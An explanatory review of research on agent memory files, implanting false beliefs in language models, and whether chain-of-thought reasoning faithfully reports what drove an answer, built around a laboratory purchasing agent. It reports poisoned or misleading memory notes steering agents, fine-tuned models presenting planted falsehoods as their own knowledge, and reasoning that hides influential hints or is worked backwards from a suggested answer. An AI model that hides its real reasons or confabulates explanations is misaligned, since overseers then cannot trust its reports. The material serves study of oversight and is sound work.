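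These results are a warning about any file of general lessons, but they do not show that an agent would ignore the line about Supplier B. Zhao and colleagues measured whether the agent succeeded, and an agent can change its actions and still succeed. They also replaced the advice with noise or platitudes, not with a plausible sentence that meant the opposite. An agent that disregards a row of symbols might still follow a clearly worded falsehood, and the refund case shows that a single tip can decide what an agent does.

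### Notes that lead the agent astray

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested whether web-browsing agents follow plausible but false advice. They gave the agents short passages of advice that referred to real buttons and menus. Some passages were helpful, and others, matched in length and layout, led to the wrong result. On up to 77 tasks, agents given the wrong advice followed it in their first action 63 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When Qwen3.5-27B followed the wrong advice, it succeeded in 23.5 per cent of runs, compared with 49.0 per cent on the same tasks without memory.

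The share of first actions overstates how often memory caused the action, because some agents would have clicked the same button anyway, and Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose outcomes memory had already affected. A second set of 231 tasks was not selected this way. On these tasks, wrong advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 percentage points, while advice about a different task on the same site changed it by less than 3 points, so the drop was caused by the content of the advice rather than by the extra text.

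This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but the two studies used different kinds of notes. An instruction to click a named button leaves little room for interpretation, whereas "refine the search" describes what a capable model would probably do anyway. The line about Supplier B is in between. It is specific, and the model could not have learned it in training, but the agent still has to work out what it means for an order.

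Chen and colleagues also added a warning to verify the memory before acting on it. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 points but also reduced the benefit of good advice by 11.0 points. Making an agent more sceptical of planted notes may therefore also make it more sceptical of corrections.

### Tracing an answer to one memory

To audit a particular order, a manager needs to know whether one line affected it. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tests each candidate memory by having the model answer three times: without the memory, with it, and with an altered version of it. Two differences in score then decide whether the agent may use the memory:

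utility = score with the memory − score without it

stability = score with the memory − score with the altered version

The method accepts a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. If the score is 0.2 without the memory, 0.9 with it and 0.3 with the altered version, utility is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2) and stability is 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3). Stability is highest when alteration destroys the memory's benefit, so it makes more sense as evidence that the memory's content mattered. Srivastava instead presents it as a check that the benefit survives alteration.

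On 87 questions about long conversations, the method had the highest average score of those compared, 0.846, and adopted none of the false memories that Srivastava had planted. But it had access to the correct answers and to labels identifying the harmful memories. A manager placing tomorrow's order has neither, though the same comparison could help explain last month's order once it is clear which supplier would have been the better choice.

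All such tests can miss a memory that the program never fetches. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express a memory's effect on a given request as a product:

effect of storing m = P(program fetches m) × effect of m once fetched

If the program fetches the line about B for one order in five, and the line then shifts the agent's choice by 0.5, the average shift is 0.1. If the program never fetches the line, the measured effect is zero, and the tester cannot tell whether the agent ignored the line or never received it. Behnam and Wang found this problem for 54 per cent of the memories needed to answer questions on the LongMemEval benchmark and 67 per cent on the LoCoMo benchmark. In 52.2 per cent of cases, changing the store did not change the text that reached the model.

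To fix this, they reserve a few places in the context for randomly chosen memories, so that every memory under test sometimes reaches the model. This raised their score for identifying required memories from 0.54 to 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates for one specific question reached 0.78, but no way of combining results from past questions predicted a memory's usefulness for new ones. A manager should therefore not expect one measure of how useful the line about Supplier B is to hold for every kind of order.

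### When the file contradicts the weights

Even a line that reaches the model may conflict with something the model learned in training. Earlier studies got different results on which source the model follows. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed a contradicting text about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the quality of the text explains the gap. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written for the purpose.

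Jeripity Venkata then asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and gave them a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the model read the sentence before answering. In another, it answered first, then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed with its answer. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions named the source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

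| Model | Sentence first, well-known facts | Own answer first, obscure facts | Own answer first, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

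When the instructions told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. Instructions had the largest effect in the study. Models also resisted the false answer more when they had already committed to an answer and when the fact was well known. DeepSeek's figures in the second condition are low partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. The study used single sentences about matters such as film directors, so the exact rates may not carry over to a memory file.

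The balance also varies between sets of questions. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that a model gave its trained answer rather than the written one 15.9 per cent of the time on one dataset and 67.1 per cent on another. It also reports that steering the model's activations towards its trained knowledge raised the 15.9 per cent to 86.5. Someone with access to the activations could thus make an agent disregard its file without editing it.

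This is mostly good for the purchasing agent. The weights contain nothing about Supplier B's recent deliveries, so they can't conflict with a line about them. The line about how long Enzyme K keeps does conflict with the weights, and the agent is less likely to follow it after writing in the same session that such enzymes spoil within a day. A manager who edits that line should start a new session and could add an instruction to follow the file on questions of storage, but the agent would then follow a mistaken or malicious line just as readily.

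### How deeply models hold implanted facts

An agent might act on a written belief in routine work but abandon it as soon as someone objects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) calls the relevant property belief depth. A model holds an implanted fact deeply if it applies the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents things it learned normally.

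The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some described plausible recent events, while others were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the prompting method, they tried 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried editing the model's weights directly to insert the facts, which worked poorly throughout.

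Prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the facts in their work. A model that had absorbed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature in code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the fact over four turns, prompted models often gave it up, while fine-tuned models usually defended it. Asking a fine-tuned Qwen model to reason for longer made little difference. Fine-tuning was less reliable for egregiously false claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

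Ordinary truth probes classified most facts implanted by prompting or fine-tuning as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a falsehood, since the difference could come from how they wrote the training documents.

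A line in a memory file is similar to a fact stated in a prompt, so the agent may act on it for weeks and then drop it when a salesman from Supplier B disputes it by email. The agent will probably hold a true correction about Supplier B more firmly than this comparison suggests, because the correction doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training. A belief that is easily dropped also helps the manager, who will want the agent to give it up when the facts change.

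Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe facts in its prompt more deeply. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new facts in that part of the prompt and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Even then, the model backed down more often when a user expressed doubt than models fine-tuned on the particular fact did.

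Despite its 0.09, the original model sometimes went along with the facts, and when it did, it almost always mentioned where they came from. The trained model presented the facts as its own knowledge, invented supporting details and sometimes dismissed the truth as outdated. Such training might make an agent follow its file more consistently, but a manager would then find it harder to trace a decision back to the file.

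### Acting against a stated belief

An agent can also have the right information, report it correctly and act against it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use memories about their users, describes an agent that had to recommend a model for summarising financial reports. The agent's memory recorded that the user generally preferred a model called Atlas. The agent acknowledged that another model, Boreal, handled figures better, but still recommended Atlas.

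Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured this kind of mismatch in a simple grid world, where an agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to decode what the agent, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, took its situation to be, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. The gap is the value it gives up by not taking the best action in light of its own belief b:

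gap = max over a′ of E_b[V(a′)] − E_b[V(a)]

Here a is the action the agent took, and V is the value of the situation an action leads to. In the earlier supplier calculation, an agent that is 90 per cent sure B is unreliable does £10 better on average by ordering from A, so if it orders from B, its gap is £10.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the agent's beliefs and its actions was 0.467 when the researchers forced it to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning narrowed the gap even though the probes decoded the agent's position less precisely afterwards. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered,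 when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

After an edit, a manager might take the shortcut of asking the agent about Supplier B. Given these failures, a correct answer shows that the model received the new line and can repeat it, but only the agent's orders show whether it acts on that line.

### Correcting a belief by editing the file

Suppose Supplier B has changed its courier and delivered on time for three months, and the manager rewrites the line. The manager should first check the text that the program sends to the model for an order, because correcting the file may not change that text. The manager should also look for other notes that depend on the old belief, such as "Use A for anything urgent", which the agent may have concluded from the late deliveries. A search for "Supplier B" would not find that note. The new line should give dates and the number of deliveries, since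 vague lessons seem to have the least effect.

The manager can then run the test from the start of this section with the old line and the new one, for several products and prices, on a copy of the agent that cannot place real orders. Some runs should include a message that disputes the correction. If the agent's choices barely change between the two lines, it may not have retrieved the line, it may be following another note or a habit in its weights, or the price difference may be so large that the line does not matter. Putting the line directly into the context tests whether retrieval is the cause.

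Some newer designs make correction harder because they copy notes into the weights. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) proposes an agent that writes new facts to an external store and later fine-tunes the model on the most valuable ones. *Route to Remember* (2026) recommends a similar division, keeping recurring knowledge in the weights and recent facts in text, and checks answers from the weights against the text. Without such a check, editing the file would leave the old belief about Supplier B in the model. The agent would probably follow the corrected line whenever the program fetched it, but could go back to avoiding B on orders where the program did not.

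## Whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to its computation

Before ordering from Supplier A, the purchasing agent's model writes out its reasoning, such as "B's last two deliveries were late and the experiment is on Thursday, so I will order from A." A manager would rather read this reasoning than rerun the agent with edited notes. But reading it can replace that test only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it gives the factors that produced the order. The model could have written the same lines even if it had chosen A because the researcher mentioned liking that supplier.

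### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an answer and correctly describes how they fit together. It doesn't have to describe every internal computation. They divide faithfulness into four conditions and illustrate some of them with a school problem: find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. In shortened form, a model might write:

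1. The longest side is √(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13.
2. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

| Condition | Met | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance: each step makes a difference | If someone changes 13 to 14 in step 1, the model answers 31 | The model answers 30 whatever step 1 contains, because it remembers this triangle |
| Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning | The model gets 30 by adding the three sides | The prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", which the model copies without comment |
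| Completeness: nothing important is missing | The two steps include everything that affected the answer | The model also relied on a note in the prompt that gave the answer as 30, and leaves it out |
| Soundness: the steps follow correct rules | Both steps are correct | The model adds the shorter sides to get 17 for the longest side, and answers 34 |

Soundness helps a reader decide whether to trust the answer, while the other three conditions concern how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. The second view seems right. If the model really did add the two shorter sides, the line that gives 17 is an accurate report of a mistake, and a teacher would want to see it.

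The same example shows how a faithful explanation differs from a plausible one, meaning one that would convince a reader. The textbook working for a remembered answer of 30 is plausible but not faithful. The working that leads to 34 is faithful, though it wouldn't convince anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem. Developers train models on human writing and often on human approval, both of which favour plausible text.

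### The hint test

Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, so they often plant a reason and look for it in the text. The hint test works like this:

1. The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, for example A.
2. The tester asks the question again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
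3. If the model switches to C, the tester concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. A person or another model then reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Here are some invented results for 200 questions with four options each.

| Answer after the hint | Runs | Runs that mention the hint |
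|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 130 | 26 |
| The hinted answer | 50 | 15 |
| One of the other two options | 20 | 2 |

The acknowledgement rate is 15/50, or 30 per cent. It excludes the other two rows, because the model ignored the hint in those runs and so had no influence to report. The model mentioned the hint in 43 of the 200 runs (21.5 per cent), but that figure does not measure how faithful its reasoning is.

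Some switches also happen by chance. In 20 runs the model switched to one of the two options that the hint did not suggest, about ten runs for each, so perhaps ten of the 50 switches to the hinted answer had nothing to do with the hint. If the reasoning in those ten did not mention the hint, the corrected rate is 15/40, or 37.5 per cent.

The last step of the test requires judgement. As Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model may work out its answer independently and only compare it with the hint at the end. A search for the word "professor" would wrongly count that comparison as an acknowledgement that the hint influenced the answer.

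Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in the work that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discounted. Some of the planted hints were much less obvious than a stated opinion. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. The models often picked B for the new question and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong, never mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

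### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In their truncation test, they cut the reasoning short and had the model answer from what was left. *LIFT* (2025) gives a version of this test as a formula:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. The score sᵢ is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when the tester removes step i and everything after it. Suppose a model gives the answer 30 a probability of 0.9 with both steps of the triangle problem and 0.3 with neither. The score for step 1 is then log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, which means the model's answer depended on the steps. A model that has memorized the triangle problem might give 30 a probability of 0.88 without any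 steps, for a score of only 0.02.

In the error-insertion test, Lanham and colleagues used another model to add a mistake to one step of the reasoning. The mistake should carry through to the answer only if the model being tested relies on its reasoning. They also had a model paraphrase the reasoning, to check whether the exact wording contained a hidden code that the tested model could use but people could not read. They found no sign that such a code contributed much to the models' accuracy.

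The reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others. Its effect also depends on how the model produces it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) tested models that break a question into smaller questions and answer those first. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, these models changed their final answer much more often than models using an ordinary chain of thought, so they were probably relying on the reasoning more.

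Barez and colleagues identify two difficulties with these tests. A text with a missing or altered step may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone may make the model behave unpredictably. A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. They report that when Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, the model still answered 12. It may have ignored that step from the start, or it may have used the step when it was there and recalled the answer when it was not.

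Passing these tests does not show that a model's stated reasoning is faithful either, because the model could depend on every line it wrote and still leave out the hint that led it to write those lines. The tests cover causal relevance and dependence but not completeness, which the hint test covers only in part.

Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. Barez and colleagues describe work by Arcuschin and colleagues on silent error correction, in which a model makes a mistake and later continues as if it had not. In the triangle problem, it might calculate 16 for the hypotenuse and then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. Arcuschin and colleagues also found models solving hard competition problems with nonsensical leaps in their written reasoning. A careful reader can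 catch such cases because the contradiction is visible in the text.

### Hint tests on newer models

In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, the stated reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that reasoning is faithful.

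*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The test had 498 questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the user's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time, one of the two lowest rates for any kind of hint. This is a problem for the laboratory's manager, because the purchasing agent is most likely to encounter that kind of hint, as a researcher's opinion of a supplier.

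In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. In either case, a manager who reads only the agent's closing summary will miss most acknowledgements.

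Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure. In tests on 11 models in December 2025, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 runs. The rate was 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.2, 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these rates cover every run with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it and answered correctly, so they do not measure faithfulness. They correspond to the 21.5 per cent in the invented example, not the 30 per cent.

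Mehta also tried to get the models to report hints more often. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100 per cent, but the models then also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. The count of false reports may be too high, because the search for keywords such as "hint" and "notice" would also match "I notice no hints". When asked afterwards, the models said in 99.4 per cent of runs that they had noticed the hint, but this is weak evidence that they had, because they so readily reported hints that did not exist.

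Tests of DeepSeek-R1 have produced widely different results. Chua and Evans measured how often the model mentioned hints in its prompt, and Cornish and Rogers gave it 445 logic puzzles with helpful or harmful hints.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Hint mentioned |
|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues, runs in which the hint changed the answer | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Mehta, all runs with a hint | 32.3% |
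| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | under 2% |

A measured faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints, the questions and the person or program that reads the reasoning, as well as the model. Young applied three ways of classifying the reasoning to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, in every study the model left out some influences that had changed its answers or that the tester had put in plain view. None of these figures is the probability that a particular explanation is complete.

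### What the model computes when it explains

Hint tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using a method called circuit tracing. In one task, the model was asked to add 36 and 59.

As Barez and colleagues summarise the result, the model combined several internal features. Some worked like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and others calculated the sum. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1, and did not mention the lookup features. The description looks like confabulation, a plausible statement about a model's reasons that is not based on them. The training data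 contained many explanations of addition by people who carry the 1, so the model could produce another without drawing on its own computation.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how three mid-sized models add numbers and found a method equally unlike the one taught in school. The models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as someone adds hours on a clock face.

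In the addition case, the model gave its explanation after it had answered, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. But Lindsey and colleagues also traced a chain of thought that the model had worked backwards from a suggested answer. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, and this value led to 4. The tracing showed that the model had chosen 0.8 because it would produce the suggested answer. Someone who read only the derivation would think that the model had got 4 from the cosine.

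The cause of these gaps is still uncertain. Barez and colleagues suggest that they arise partly because transformers do many computations at once. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise the eight times table and calculate the quotient at the same time. A written explanation follows a single line of argument, so it can describe at most one of these routes. Barez and colleagues note that most of this evidence comes from small models.

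Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether a model uses the same internal features with and without its written reasoning. They ran each question in two ways. In one run the model answered directly, and in the other it answered with its own chain of thought in the context. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features that ideally each stand for one concept, listed the features active at the point of answering. Wang and colleagues then removed the features common to both runs from the direct run and measured the effect:

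Δp = P(answer | all features) − P(answer | shared features removed)

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6, and the features shared by the two runs had a large effect on the answer. If it stays near 0.9, the shared features had little effect.

The experiments tested five models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Removing the shared features greatly lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other active features barely changed it. But the amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of this effect, since runs with above-average overlap had an above-average effect only 54 per cent of the time. Some of the features that mattered also never appeared in the written reasoning. On one question about Chinese folk art, the active features included one for translation from Chinese into English, which the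 model did not discuss.

The results are evidence that written reasoning has something to do with how these models reach their answers. But Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer both ways, so the test leaves out cases where reasoning changed the answer. Shared features also do not show that a particular sentence is accurate, because a model could activate the same concepts while solving a problem and while writing a misleading account of the solution.

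### Omissions and falsehoods

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness because they treat every omission as a failure. A short text can't describe everything that influenced an answer, and a reason can be genuine without being the only one. If the purchasing agent writes that it chose A because of B's late deliveries, and the researcher's liking for A also influenced the choice, the explanation is incomplete but not false.

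They first repeated the usual hint test on three small models from Meta and Google. At least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed, in line with earlier work. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed chains with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60 per cent for one model and hint. They also trained the model to forget individual steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failed chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer. So the models were often using reasoning that the hint test had labelled unfaithful.

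To measure how much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, they compared two effects on the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

The new reasoning is what the model writes after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.10 with no hint and the original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises p to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. Swapping in the new reasoning without the hint raises p from 0.10 to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25.

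Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a clear indirect effect for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the idea that the model took the answer from the hint and justified it afterwards.

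This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the model's output, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on that reasoning. Suppose the researcher's remark leads the purchasing agent to focus on supplier B's late deliveries and ignore supplier A's high prices, and the agent then follows its own argument. Every sentence in the argument is true and affects the order, but the manager still doesn't learn why the agent considered one supplier's faults and not the other's.

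Their other main argument is that the models might acknowledge the hint if they had more chances. They sampled many runs per question and estimated the probability that at least one run in k acknowledges the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If two runs in ten acknowledge the hint, the value is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.67 for k = 4. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. The value barely rose with k for the metadata hint and for a hint made of black squares.

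Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that the hint always shapes the reasoning, which does not always have room to mention it. But a model that acknowledged the hint at random in 13 per cent of runs would produce the same rise, with an 89 per cent chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 runs. If it almost never acknowledged the hint, the curve would stay nearly flat. A manager also reads the reasoning behind one order, not the best of 16 versions. Only 36 per cent of the acknowledgements that their judging model flagged were real, and it missed 69 per cent of the real ones. They still reached the same conclusions from the three-dots and forgetting tests when they kept only cases in which the hint's words did not appear at all.

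They are right that an omission is not a falsehood, and that "unfaithful reasoning" covers failures of very different severity. The backward derivation of 4 misleads the reader about where the answer came from, while the purchasing agent's account omits a minor influence but is mostly accurate. Barez and colleagues similarly describe reasoning that hides a shortcut as lossy rather than false, and still useful once someone has checked it.

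### Predicting what the model will do next

A manager who reads an explanation often wants to know what the agent will do in a slightly different case. If the agent avoided B because of late deliveries, it should order from B once B is punctual. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question and the first model's answer. It then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

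gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues prefer this to hint tests because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves less to measure. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in a pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. With five predictors, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per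 cent across the models.

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help, whether or not it came from the model that gave the answer. To test this, a control experiment replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and the gains for the other families fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that models from other families lack, but it accounts for only a small part of the gain.

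Between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. But most misleading explanations did not follow this pattern. On the income questions, a change in education or occupation was more likely to make an explanation misleading than a change in sex or race, so the models seem to have struggled to describe complicated criteria more than they hid prejudice.

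This test also measures whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers, while circuit tracing examines how the model produces them. A predictor who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other simple sums, although the account was wrong about the mechanism. Good predictions may be enough for the manager, who wants to know which supplier the agent will choose next month, but not for someone who needs to know whether the agent has an undisclosed aim that will affect its orders only in unusual circumstances. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average, and that they tested models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

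Models can also predict their own behavior. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, and found that the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations also tended to improve with size in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, but they found no clear trend among commercial models, and Barez and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models were less faithful. The problem may therefore persist as models grow.

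Training might make models' self-descriptions more faithful. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a self-description as faithful when it matches the model's behaviour, and argues that developers should train for that match directly.

### How researchers rely on the chain of thought

Many researchers already treat the chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o classified each paper, based on excerpts, by how much it relied on the reasoning to show how the model works. In 18.6 per cent of the papers, a central part of the method depended on this, for example when researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning. In another 3.1 per cent, a claim about safety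 or deployment depended on it. The main claims of these two groups, 21.7 per cent of all the papers, would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, and that share did not fall over the period.

The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), though these samples are small. The overall figure of about a fifth is approximate because it depends on GPT-4o's judgement of selected passages. It covers only papers about chain of thought, which are the most likely to make such claims.

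Barez and colleagues object to treating the chain of thought as a sufficient explanation of a model's computation. They argue that anyone who claims it is one should test the reasoning and publish the results. They still recommend using the chain of thought for communication between people and models, and for monitoring, where the text can reveal a bad intention without describing the whole computation. They also accept that a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without its written steps.

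Such a test of the purchasing agent can be simple. If the model writes that it chose A because B had been late, the manager can delete the researcher's remark about A and rerun the order several times on a copy of the agent. If the agent now chooses B in most runs, the remark affected the choice and the explanation left it out. But the manager has to suspect the remark first, and the written reasoning gives no reason to.

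## Whether readable text is understood correctly

Even if the purchasing agent's reasoning includes everything that led to an order, the manager can misunderstand it. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text, and a text can be legible without being faithful, or the reverse.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | "B's last two deliveries were late, so I will order from A", when the late deliveries decided the order | The same sentence, when the researcher's liking for A decided it |
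| Hard to read | "B 2L, gated Thu → A", when the late deliveries and Thursday's experiment decided the order | The same string, when the researcher's liking for A decided it |

Readers notice when they can't follow a text. They are less likely to notice when they follow it easily but misjudge which parts mattered or take a word in a different sense from the model's.

### Judging which steps matter

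A long chain of thought can contain hundreds of steps, and a reader has to guess which ones made a difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared such guesses with measurements. They define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Let s be the question and the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its actual final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability if it continues after a. These probabilities were estimated by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point.

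In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important. The remark about the setup left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the one about point A uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

The judges in this study were four Qwen language models with up to 32 billion parameters, which rated the steps in maths solutions by a much smaller Qwen model. Only about 2 per cent of the steps were consequential, meaning that they very probably changed the probability by more than 0.1. The best judge scored only a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

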